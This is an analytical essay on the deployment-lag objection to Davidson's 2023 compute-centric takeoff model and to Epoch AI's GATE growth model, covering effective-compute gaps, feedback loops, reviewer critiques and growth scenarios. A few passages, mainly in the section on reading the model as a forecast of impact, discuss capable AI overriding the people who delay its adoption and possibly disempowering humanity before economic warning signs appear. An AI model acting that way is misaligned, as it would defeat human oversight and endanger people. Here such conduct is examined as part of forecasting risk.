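# The deployment-lag objection to Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff

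## Davidson's 2023 model and the delays it contains

In 2023, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation to forecast how quickly AI might go from being able to do a modest share of human cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Critics who raise the deployment-lag objection say that the simulation treats tasks AI could do as tasks it is already doing, and so leaves out the time that adoption, integration and regulation take.

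Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from significantly capable to capable of replacing all human thinking. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured it as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, roughly what people earned by doing it. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that goes to labour, so AI that took over 20% of the work would add something like $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving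 cars could carry AI past 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

### Distance and speed

The method is to estimate a distance, estimate a speed, and divide one by the other. The distance is an amount of computation. Training a large AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which the field counts in FLOP (floating-point operations), and better algorithms get the same result from fewer of them. Effective compute combines the two: it is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run at any moment,

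effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add, and the sum is the speed.

The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, and he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. In his central scenario, using 2020 algorithms, the 20% milestone takes 10³² FLOP and the 100% milestone takes 10³⁶.

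Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for these figures is thin. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap nearer 100,000-fold. Extrapolating a long way from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap of about 100-fold. Between the two milestones, he assumes that each further tenfold increase in compute unlocks more tasks than the one before.

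### The feedback loop

Effective compute grows through higher spending, better chips and better algorithms, and in Davidson's simulation AI helps with all three. A larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks in algorithm research, chip design and the wider economy, so research speeds up and output grows. Higher output pays for more chips, and the next training run is larger again. The extra computing power also runs more copies of existing AI, which puts more AI workers on every automated task. Epoch AI, a research group that later built its own growth model, GATE, wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced an online version where readers can enter their own assumptions.

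Davidson's full report, the *Takeoff speeds report*, sets out a simplified version of the mathematics. For algorithm research, the total research input I is

I = L¹⁻ᶠ × Cᶠ,

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. At f = 0 people do all the research, and at f = 1 AI does. The growth rate of I is then (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. Suppose that C grows at 100% a year, a ballpark figure from the report, while rising investment on its own would make human inputs grow at 25%. AI's contribution is f × 100%, so it overtakes the human one when f passes a quarter. The simulation itself uses a less forgiving equation, in which the tasks left to people hold the total back more, and the crossover comes somewhat later.

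The loop greatly shortens the predicted takeoff. Davidson first did a rough calculation that left out AI automation, which he compares to a world where people use AI only for demos, and got a takeoff of about 8 years. In the central scenario, the full simulation gives about 12 years without automation and about 5 with it. The assumption about deployment therefore affects both the predicted economic growth and how soon AI becomes able to do everything, because using AI in research speeds up its development. Even a lag that never ended could not stretch takeoff much beyond 12 years in the central scenario, provided that investment still grew as fast as Davidson assumes. That is a big assumption, since investors might not keep spending on AI that nobody used.

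### When a task counts as automated

The *Takeoff speeds report* counts a task as fully automated once someone has done a training run big enough to develop AI that can perform it, and there is enough computing power to run AIs in place of all the people who do it. The second condition rarely causes a delay, because there are nearly always enough chips to run the AI by the time it is capable enough. So in practice f depends almost entirely on the size of the largest training run to date.

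Davidson grants in footnote 147 that AI might be able to do a task, with affordable computing power available, and still not do it because of "regulations, incumbents resisting automation, or just the minor effort" of fitting it into a workflow. He adds that the model has no delay between having enough compute to automate a task and automating it. A large part of the dispute is about whether the effort of integration is minor.

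The equation uses a single number, f, for both the share of tasks that AI could do and the share that it does, although the two differ in a real economy. If laboratories used AI for 10% of their research tasks when it could readily do 30%, the simulation would still set f at 30%.

### What "readily" allows for

The milestones allow for some friction by requiring that AI can "readily" perform a task. This means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that an organisation that made them a priority could finish them within a year. An AI system that could process an insurer's claims, but only after a three-year rebuild of the insurer's records, would not meet this definition.

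This condition concerns only what an organisation could do, so it doesn't limit how long organisations take when they have other priorities, as most do. The simulation also doesn't include the year as a delay. It counts a task as automated as soon as the task meets the condition and there are enough chips to run the AI.

The allowance also means that a practical obstacle that would slow adoption in a real firm can make takeoff faster in Davidson's framework, because takeoff starts later. Automating part of a job is often awkward, because someone has to redesign the rest of the job around the machine. If this problem is severe, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks must already be close to doing whole jobs unaided, so it has little further to go to reach 100%. Davidson counts this as a reason for a smaller effective FLOP gap.

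### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is the speed at which AI goes from being able to perform some cognitive tasks to being able to perform all of them. The interval from 20% to 100% measures this speed. Impact takeoff is the speed at which AI's actual effect on the world grows from significant to transformative, where "transformative" means a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

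Impact takeoff could be slower or faster than capabilities takeoff, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. It would be slower if capabilities rose quickly but regulation and safety concerns kept advanced AI out of the economy, and those barriers gave way over several decades. It would be faster if delays shrank as AI improved, because weak systems would wait years for adoption while strong ones would go into use almost immediately. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast. He considers his framework most reliable for capabilities, and warns that the impact figures he reports, such as growth in world output, do not account for the various possible delays.

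### How much automation adds to output

Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. AI at least matches the old human output on its half, and total output doubles. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). The number of AI workers is easy to increase, so the automated half can soon produce far more than people did there. How much this raises total output depends on how far the tasks people still do limit it. Under Davidson's best guess about that bottleneck, unlimited AI on the automated half would raise output by a further factor of four. Automating 50% of tasks therefore raises output by a factor of 2 to 8.

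A footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the summary gives the upper limit as (1/(1 − x))³ at Davidson's preferred setting. By the same formulas, automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by about 1.2 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by about 4 to 60.

Under these formulas, if AI could do half of all tasks but was doing only a tenth of them, the range would fall from between 2 and 8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Even the lower end assumes that workers displaced from automated tasks move to the remaining ones immediately, an assumption Davidson lists as a separate limitation of the model.

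### The delays that are in the model

The simulation does contain several sources of delay besides the one-year allowance, and some of them look like deployment lags at first glance.

The first delay to take effect is in investment. It ends when AI becomes capable enough to cause what Davidson calls "wake-up", the point at which investors and governments see AI's potential and start to raise spending faster. In the central scenario this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, although a footnote in the Open Philanthropy copy gives 3%. The labour and equipment that go into chip research grow at about 4% a year before wake-up and about 17% afterwards. Growth in human labour for algorithm research rises less, from about 20% to 25% a year. The share of the world's computing power used for the largest training run also begins to triple each year, until it reaches a cap. Davidson supposes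 that either revenue from AI products or impressive demonstrations might cause wake-up, but he models neither. In the central scenario wake-up comes before the 20% milestone, so the interval he measures excludes the slow years before wake-up.

A better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips, whereas a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip already in use, as the *Takeoff speeds report* points out. The simulation adds each year's production to the world's existing stock of computing power, so a new design takes time to make up much of the total. It also has an optional lag between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it. This setting is labelled "hardware adoption delay" on the website, but it has nothing to do with customers adopting AI. Its central value is one year, its optimistic value is zero, and its cautious value is two and a half years, about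 the time it takes to build a new chip factory.

The model also includes tasks that AI cannot do. Some are cognitive tasks that it cannot do yet, which become more of a bottleneck as AI automates the others. The rest are always done by machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if AI automated every cognitive task, with unlimited copies but no additional equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and the pace of chip research about a hundredfold. The computing power needed for experiments limits algorithm research in the same way. These limits reduce the effect of automation but do not affect when it happens.

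None of these is a lag between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it. A user of the website can slow chip production, postpone wake-up or make the remaining human tasks limit growth more, but can't add a delay for cases such as a hospital taking six years to adopt a diagnostic system that already works.

### What the simulation gives

To produce a forecast, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges Davidson had chosen. In the June 2023 results, which are conditional on full automation arriving by 2100, the median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.8 and 12.5 years.

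| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, tasks in the whole economy | Years from 20% to 100%, tasks in AI software and chip research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The median is shorter than the central scenario's 5 years for two reasons. Davidson redrew any combination of inputs which implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which reduced the typical gap from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000. The random draws also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already be doing much of it when automation of the wider economy reached 20%. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for the arrival of AI that could do all cognitive work, whereas the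 June 2023 summary gives 2.9 years and 2043.

These figures all measure capabilities. The same runs also produced impact figures, where the missing lag is harder to overlook. In the median case, world output is doubling every 8.4 years five years before AI can readily automate everything. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years two years before that point and 0.7 years one year before. In 2019, world output was doubling about every 19 years. Davidson says in a footnote that the absence of deployment lags strongly suggests these growth rates are too high, and he lengthened his personal forecast of capabilities takeoff partly because of such lags.

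## The objection in 2023 and Davidson's replies

The deployment-lag objection consists of four complaints that need separate answers. First, readers may mistake the three-year median for a forecast of AI's effect on the world. Second, the feedback loop includes research that AI could do but may not be doing. Third, Davidson relies on a smaller effective FLOP gap to allow for some of the missing delay, and this may be a poor substitute. Fourth, he infers from AI's low revenue that it could do very little, which would be a bad inference if the lag were long.

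### Reading three years as a forecast of impact

The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the model in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He reported that Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs and AI that can do all of them. He explained that "can" meant clever enough in theory, and that actually automating the jobs was up to companies. This is looser than Davidson's "readily", which also limits the effort needed to adapt the work. Later in the post, Alexander wrote that takeoff "will go from 20% of the economy to 100% in ~3 years", which sounds as if AI has already taken over the work. If Alexander slipped in a careful summary, other readers probably will too.

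Davidson's definition answers the complaint, because the three years measure what AI could readily do. He chose that measure because forecasting impact requires everything that forecasting capabilities does, plus assumptions about regulation, scarce equipment and the labour of fitting AI into existing work. Those assumptions also vary by field. For example, regulators might keep AI out of medicine but have no effect on its use in writing algorithms.

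How a lag changes the speed of impact depends on whether the lag grows or shrinks. Suppose AI takes five years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, and measure impact by the share of tasks that AI actually does. Then

impact takeoff = 5 years + lag at the end − lag at the start.

A constant lag of three years moves both milestones back by three years and leaves five years between them. If the lag shrinks from five years to one, AI reaches 20% of actual work in year 5 and 100% in year 6, so the milestones are only one year apart. The lag could also grow, for instance if the last tasks to be automated were the most heavily regulated.

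| Lag when AI can do 20% of tasks | Lag when AI can do 100% | Impact takeoff | Time from AI doing 20% to AI being able to do 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years | 5 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| 1 year | 5 years | 9 years | 4 years |

Davidson expects impact takeoff to be slower than capabilities takeoff overall, although competition could limit the delays in strategically important fields. But he allows that most of AI's impact might come suddenly, once AI is superhuman and can either speed up its own adoption or override the people holding it back.

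A lag is not necessarily reassuring, as the last column of the table shows. Davidson thinks that AI able to do every cognitive task could very likely disempower humanity if it tried. He expects the gap between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI becoming that dangerous to be many years shorter than in the simulation, "and plausibly negative". The danger could therefore come before the economic boom that people might have expected as a warning.

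### Counting capable AI as working AI

The lag in the feedback loop is a more serious problem, because it affects the capabilities forecast itself. If laboratories take a year to start using a system that could help with their research, that year's research goes more slowly and the next system arrives later. Davidson accepts this and says he therefore expects takeoff, on his main measure, to be slower than the model predicts.

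A fixed lag matters most when capabilities are rising fastest. If the share of research tasks that AI can do rises by 10 percentage points in a year, a one-year lag leaves the share it is doing 10 points behind, and a 40-point rise leaves it 40 points behind. AI progress accelerates through takeoff in the simulation, so the missing lag would matter most in the later years.

Davidson's main reply is that the lags that matter for the loop should be short. AI research and chip production don't deal with the public, so they face fewer regulations and less backlash from customers who distrust AI. A hospital or insurer that adopts AI slowly affects the loop only indirectly, by holding down the economic output that pays for chips. This effect is also weaker in Davidson's equations than AI's effect on research. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI contributes more than rising human investment to growth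 in chip spending only after automation reaches about 45%, compared with about a quarter for research.

A reviewer whom Davidson asked to comment on the report gives this reply some support. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer describes AI research as close to purely cognitive work, with perhaps fewer workflows to rearrange than in other fields. The reviewer also thinks the AI industry is probably better placed than almost any other to remove the obstacles that arise, and has more reason to.

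Still, regulations and wary customers are only two causes of delay. Laboratories also have to build tools around a new system, check its output and reorganise their teams, and this work is no easier when the public isn't involved. The argument looks weaker for chips than for algorithms. Chip manufacturers have their own reasons to be careful about changing a working production line, and Davidson allows that lags might be so long that AI becomes able to do everything before earlier systems have had much effect on hardware.

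The length of takeoff without help from AI limits how much all this could matter. Davidson's summary gives a length of about 12 years in the best-guess scenario. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years, along with figures for four other scenarios.

| Scenario | Takeoff with AI automation | Takeoff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years |
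| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

Any real lag would give a result between the two columns, again assuming investment keeps growing. A critic who thinks laboratories are very slow to use their own systems could therefore argue for a takeoff of perhaps 8 or 10 years in the best-guess case, but not 30. In the aggressive scenario, even an endless lag makes little practical difference, since takeoff still lasts less than a year. Davidson explains that when the effective FLOP gap is small, developers can cross most of it without help from AI, just by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run.

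### Using a smaller gap in place of a delay

Davidson's other reply is that weaker AI will probably face longer lags than stronger AI, which makes takeoff faster. He distinguishes the actual lag from the necessary lag, the time an organisation would need if it prioritised adoption. At both milestones, "readily" means that the necessary lag is below a year, so practical friction narrows the effective FLOP gap.

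He gives a toy example with 100 basic tasks, in which every job is made up of 90 of them. Because partial automation is awkward, a firm can't use AI in a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, firms will typically start to automate jobs when it has learned about 89 of the 100, and finish when it has learned nearly all of them. Years of progress would have almost no effect on employment, and then partial and full automation would arrive close together.

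Davidson therefore cites practical friction in arguing for both slow and fast takeoffs. His strongest case for a slow takeoff includes the delays in deploying AI that he left out of the model, and his strongest case for a fast one includes the difficulty of partially automating jobs.

The reviewer objects to this substitution under the heading "Unmodeled Deployment Time Lags" and rates the problem as medium in severity. He or she agrees that a delay and a smaller gap can both shorten takeoff, but argues that takeoff might look completely different in the two cases. A smaller gap reduces the distance to cross without slowing the feedback loop, while a delay slows the loop because each improvement has to wait before it can contribute to the next.

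The reviewer's example is what Davidson calls a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In Davidson's model, this happens if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms. His central estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research, and he thinks such a singularity is more likely than not once AI can do all the research. In the purely mathematical version, technology would become infinitely advanced in a finite time. The reviewer points out that this can't happen unless the delay between inventing something and using it also falls to zero.

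A simple equation shows why. Let x be the level of technology, and suppose that it grows at a rate equal to its own square:

x′(t) = x(t)², with x(0) = 1.

The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and infinity after one year. Now add a lag, so that growth depends on the technology of a year earlier:

x′(t) = x(t − 1)², with x = 1 throughout the year before the start.

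Technology now reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13.3 after three and about 78 after four. It never becomes infinite, because its growth at any moment depends on its level a year earlier, which was finite. A smaller gap would be like starting further along the original curve, which would still become infinite, but sooner. Starting at x = 2, it would do so after six months.

The reviewer is right that one can't substitute for the other, but growth with the lag still accelerates. Technology doubles in the first year and multiplies nearly sixfold in the fourth. No real technology becomes infinitely advanced, and Davidson assumes that returns to research fall as algorithms approach physical limits. In practice, the lag's importance depends on how long it is compared with the time technology takes to double.

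Near the end of takeoff, even a short lag could be long compared with the time AI takes to improve. Davidson estimates that once AI can do all cognitive work, the efficiency of algorithms might double within about a month. If researchers had to wait three months to use each improvement, the wait would largely determine how fast AI progressed. Some waiting may be unavoidable even in a laboratory with no bureaucracy, because an improved training method may produce better AI workers only after a new training run, which can take months. Davidson mentions this bottleneck but still expects AI to go from matching people at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year.

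The reviewer asks Davidson either to argue openly that delays shrink towards zero as AI approaches full automation, which the reviewer finds plausible, or to include the delays in the model. The reviewer sees a good chance that new algorithmic tricks will make takeoff much faster than Davidson forecasts, and is not arguing for a slow takeoff in general.

### Inferring ability from revenue

A lag could also distort the model's starting point, a problem missing from Davidson's list of limitations. He estimated how much AI could already do in the early 2020s partly from revenue. If 20% of cognitive tasks are worth about $10 trillion a year, 1% should be worth about $500 billion. Since estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, Davidson concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

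This inference affects the results because Davidson used it both to justify the 1% limit on his random draws and to set the shape of the curve that relates training compute to tasks. His best guess was that going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes at least as large an increase in compute, measured in powers of ten, as going from 20% to 100%. But he set the first increase at half the size of the second, because otherwise some plausible scenarios would imply that existing AI could already do far more than its revenue suggested.

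But revenue depends on what customers are using. If adoption takes years, AI that could readily do several per cent of tasks could still earn little revenue, and Davidson will have thrown out some scenarios he should have kept. Many of these would combine a large gap with fairly low requirements for full automation. Throwing them out made the typical gap smaller, which Davidson says shortened the median takeoff from about 5 years to about 4. Correcting for a lag would therefore lengthen takeoff by up to a year or so. It would also bring full automation forward, because a larger gap below the same endpoint means AI reaches 20% and starts helping with research sooner.

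The inference is shaky, but a lag of a year or two would not overturn it. The market estimates were between 5 and 50 times below $500 billion. Davidson's sources suggested that the value added by AI was doubling about every two years. If ability was growing at the same pace, a two-year lag would account for only a factor of two. A factor of 5 would require a lag of nearly 5 years, and a factor of 50 about 11 years. Low prices could also explain some of the shortfall, since AI that does a job for a tenth of the wage earns a tenth of the revenue. Davidson had other evidence, including his own experience of using GPT-2 and GPT-3, which convinced him that AI was nowhere near 20%.

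### Displaced workers and the adjusted forecast

The simulation moves displaced workers to the remaining tasks immediately, so it overstates how many people work on tasks that AI can't do. Davidson thinks this matters if AI takes over whole jobs, but less if it takes over parts of them, because people can then carry on with the rest. He also expects it to affect the general economy more than AI research. AI might take over all of trucking, for example, but he doesn't expect it to take over one job within AI research while leaving people to do the others.

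In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter disputes the assumption about workers, arguing that displaced workers often don't find equally productive work. This is one of his five arguments for longer timelines, none of which is directly about deployment lag. He cites research on American telephone operators, who were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations a decade after automation took their jobs. He suggests that automating half of all tasks might multiply output by 1.5, whereas Davidson's formula gives at least 2. The formula gives 1.5 if only half of the displaced workers move successfully to the remaining tasks. Slower economic growth would then mean less money for chips and research.

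A commenter on Kannegieter's review argues that companies that have recently invested in equipment will lobby against anything that makes it obsolete, and that workers who stand to lose their jobs will side with them. Together they could delay automation for longer than either group could alone. This seems a good reason to expect long lags in established industries, but it applies less to AI laboratories, which have few old factories to protect.

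Davidson adjusted the simulation's results by eye to allow for delays, generally making takeoff about 30% longer. The adjustment covers lags in using AI for AI research, the time workers take to move, and work the model leaves out, such as gathering data. He does not say how much of the adjustment is for each. He also added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mainly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly.

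The two changes nearly cancel at the median, which rises from 2.9 years to 3, but they widen the distribution. His 10th percentile falls from 0.8 years to 0.3, while his 80th rises from 7.6 to 10 and his 90th from 12.5 to 20. For tasks in AI research, the median rises from 4.3 years to 5.

Lengthening the best-guess takeoff of 5 years by 30% would add a year and a half, whereas removing AI's help adds 9 years. Davidson is therefore assuming that laboratories and chip companies will get most of the benefit of new systems fairly quickly. He allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusual effort to slow down, such as developers holding back a system for more than six months because they fear a catastrophe.

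## Later growth models and Epoch AI's GATE

Davidson adjusted his results by eye to allow for deployment lags. Later modellers wrote obstacles to automation into their equations, but most of these obstacles limit what AI can ever do or how quickly people can build it, and few delay the use of AI that is already capable.

### Tasks that AI never does

The online post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies Davidson's model to allow for work that only humans do. It gives several reasons to expect such work. State bar associations threatened the startup DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have GPT-4 feed instructions to a lawyer in court. Governments might never automate judges or politicians, and fancy buildings still hire doormen although automatic doors are common. The post grants that these barriers limit deployment, not capability, but points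 out that economic growth depends on deployment.

The author capped the share of tasks that AI could ever automate and left the rest of Davidson's model alone.

| Highest share of tasks AI can automate | Years of double-digit growth | Peak annual growth in world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 onwards | 85% |
| 95% | 2037–2084 | 71% |
| 80% | 2038–2052 | 44% |
| 60% | 2038–2048 | 23% |
| 40% | 2044–2049 | 12% |
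| 20% | None | 6% |

If a fifth of tasks always require humans, those tasks will eventually limit output however many AI workers there are, because the economy needs some of every task. But by Davidson's formulas, automating the other 80% multiplies output by between 5 and 125, so growth is very fast while the economy climbs towards that limit. Growth then falls back to the rate at which the human fifth improves.

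A delay in adoption leaves the eventual level of output unchanged, because AI does every task in the end, but it spreads the increase over more years if firms and industries adopt at different times. A fivefold rise in output requires growth of 38% a year over 5 years, but only 5.5% a year over 30. Slow adoption could therefore prevent explosive growth even if AI eventually did everything, whereas a permanent ban on automating a fifth of tasks might not. The post is a good reply to people who think a few protected professions would keep growth normal, but it doesn't answer the deployment-lag objection, because in the modified model, AI still starts doing all the other tasks immediately.

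The author also tried making some tasks much harder for AI to learn, as might be true of robotics. If 30% of tasks need up to a billion times more training compute than the rest, peak growth in this version falls from 109% to 35%. Full automation then comes 24 years after double-digit growth begins, compared with 5 years otherwise, because AI takes longer to become capable of the hardest tasks rather than because it is deployed slowly.

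A technical note in the post comes closer to the objection. Davidson's model starts with AI able to do less than 1% of tasks, but the author thinks current AI could already do more. If slow deployment explains the difference, the author argues, the model should apply a lag to all automation, including automation by much more advanced AI, though the post does not add one.

### How GATE turns investment into growth

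*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch AI's model, which has the same general structure as Davidson's. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Unlike Davidson's 20% and 100% milestones, GATE's task shares cover physical as well as cognitive work.

Investment goes into chips and data centres, research on better chips, and research on better algorithms. About 30% of existing computing power wears out each year. The model then divides effective compute between training AI and running it.

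Training determines which tasks AI can do. With the default settings, the share of tasks that AI can automate is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀),

where C is the effective compute used in training, with an allowance for the extra ability AI gains from more computing power when it runs. Automation starts to rise at C₀, about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and is complete at C₁, about 3 × 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase in between automates another 15% of tasks. By this equation, going from 20% to 100% takes roughly 200,000 times more effective compute, compared with Davidson's best guess of 10,000 for cognitive tasks.

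Erdil and colleagues chose the 10% starting point so that the model's spending on computing, as a share of world output, matches actual spending. Like Davidson's estimate from revenue, this starting point would be too low if firms were slow to adopt AI.

The computing power left for running AI supplies "digital workers", each equivalent to one person doing a given task. Digital workers, human workers and ordinary capital together produce output. As in Davidson's model, tasks are complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output.

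GATE differs most from Davidson's model in how it sets investment. In Davidson's model, investors raise spending at assumed rates after wake-up. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. By default the planner knows in advance how automation will go and invests heavily from the first year, so there is no delay before wake-up. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion.

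GATE also has a different feedback loop. Davidson puts AI workers directly into AI research, whereas research in GATE depends on how much money the planner spends on it. This difference matters for the objection because Davidson's main reply was that AI laboratories would adopt their own systems quickly. In GATE, the loop runs through the output of the whole economy, including hospitals and insurers that are slow to adopt AI. Their lag would leave less money for chips and research, and would make early investment less attractive by delaying its returns. The effect might be small at first, since the planner can pay for the initial investment out of ordinary output.

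### The frictions in GATE

GATE always includes a cost for expanding computing power quickly. Chip factories take about two years to build, and their specialised equipment is hard to produce in a hurry. Let g be the computing power bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default settings, the equation in the paper implies that the buyer pays

((1 + 2g)⁴ − 1) / 8g

times the normal price. Adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price per chip, adding 50% costs 3.75 times as much, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. A milder version of this cost applies to ordinary capital.

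This cost is the friction in GATE that most resembles a deployment lag. AI that can do a task can't replace everyone who does it until there are enough chips, and the cost spreads chip purchases over several years. But it represents the difficulty of making computing power, and it would be the same even if every customer adopted AI on the day it became available.

Users can switch on three more frictions. The first reduces the benefit of research spending, to represent developers who invest too little because competitors copy their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

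GATE's default makes the same assumption about displaced workers as Davidson's model, and the third setting is the opposite extreme. With the default figures, unlimited AI on half of all tasks multiplies the economy's effective labour by up to 5.8 if displaced workers move, and by up to 2.9 if they don't.

Potlogea and Ho compared the default model with a version with all three optional frictions on. By default, annual growth in world output can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. With the frictions on, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive only around full automation. In that version, the planner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.

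Turning on the research and uncertainty settings also lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research setting alone barely changes it, so most of the fall depends on the uncertainty setting.

These frictions reduced growth less than Potlogea and Ho expected, and they concluded that explosive growth is possible in a wider range of scenarios than they had thought. Their conclusion is reasonable for the frictions they tested, but they did not test slow adoption.

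### No delay for capable AI

The equation for production shows what is missing. Number the tasks from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty, and let f(t) be the share that AI can automate at time t. The amount of task i that the economy does is then

human workers + digital workers, if i ≤ f(t);
human workers only, if i > f(t).

Like Davidson's model, GATE uses the same f for what AI can do and what the economy can use it for. Digital workers can start on a task as soon as AI can do it. GATE has no term for the time a firm takes to rewrite its software, train its staff or get a regulator's approval.

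Cost can still delay the use of capable AI. After the latest training run, AI can do some tasks only by using far more computing power each time, by default up to 100,000 times more. The planner may not think this worth paying for until computing gets cheaper. Potlogea and Ho note that full automation in their results means that AI can do every task, not that it is doing them all. But the planner uses AI for a task as soon as it is worth the cost, so the model still leaves out delays such as an organisation taking three years to adopt a profitable system.

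GATE's uncertainty setting doesn't account for deployment lag either. It makes the planner uncertain about what AI will be able to do, but not about whether people will use it once it can. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that sceptics have criticised GATE for leaving out the diffusion of technology through the economy. They also suggest that investors may expect regulatory barriers to adoption, which could be one reason real investment is so far below the planner's.

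Erdil and colleagues say that future versions of GATE may include regulations that restrict the automation of certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges. Unless these restrictions expired, they would act like the ceiling in the post on partial automation. As shown above, a ceiling has quite different effects from a lag.

The omission is more serious for GATE than for Davidson's main forecast because GATE's headline results are about economic growth, while Davidson's main measure is what AI could readily do. Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes world output as the central measure in both GATE and Davidson's report, but this is right only for GATE. If AI could do 40% of tasks while firms still used it for the 10% with which the simulation starts, most of the 12% growth in the cautious version would not have happened yet.

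GATE replaces assumed investment with investment that responds to expected returns, and it shows that growth can still be fast even with expensive chips, cautious investors and workers who never change jobs. It therefore answers part of the objection, but it gives no evidence on how long capable AI would go unused.

### Caveats and reviews

Epoch AI's documentation describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions rather than as its own forecasts. It recommends using the model for general patterns, because the exact numbers are much less reliable. In its announcement, *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), Epoch AI reported growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. It also noted that leaving out progress in technologies other than AI makes the modeled growth too slow, while assuming that AI can do physical work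 without robots makes it too fast.

Potlogea and Ho consider the default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Actual investment has also stayed far below the planner's choice. In its research collection *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, whereas the planner initially invests 24% of world output.

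Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE. In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks GATE shows better than earlier models how automation makes money that then pays for chip factories. But he believes it makes "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions, which in effect ignore AI that is faster or better than people. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, it was much less aggressive than his median forecast. He had spent about three hours on the review and was unsure whether different settings could fix the problem.

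The model's design supports his complaint. Training is valuable in GATE mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do, so once AI can do them all, the planner stops spending computing power on training. According to the documentation, predictions near and after full automation are likely to be poor. GATE also caps algorithmic efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE can't represent a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI improves itself rapidly without much economic growth.

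GATE could thus overestimate how quickly the economy will grow and underestimate how quickly AI will advance. Adding an adoption lag would lower growth in the years before full automation, while adding superhuman research could bring full automation forward. The two errors don't cancel out, because correcting either one would make it more likely that AI becomes dangerous before it has large economic effects, a possibility Davidson also raised.

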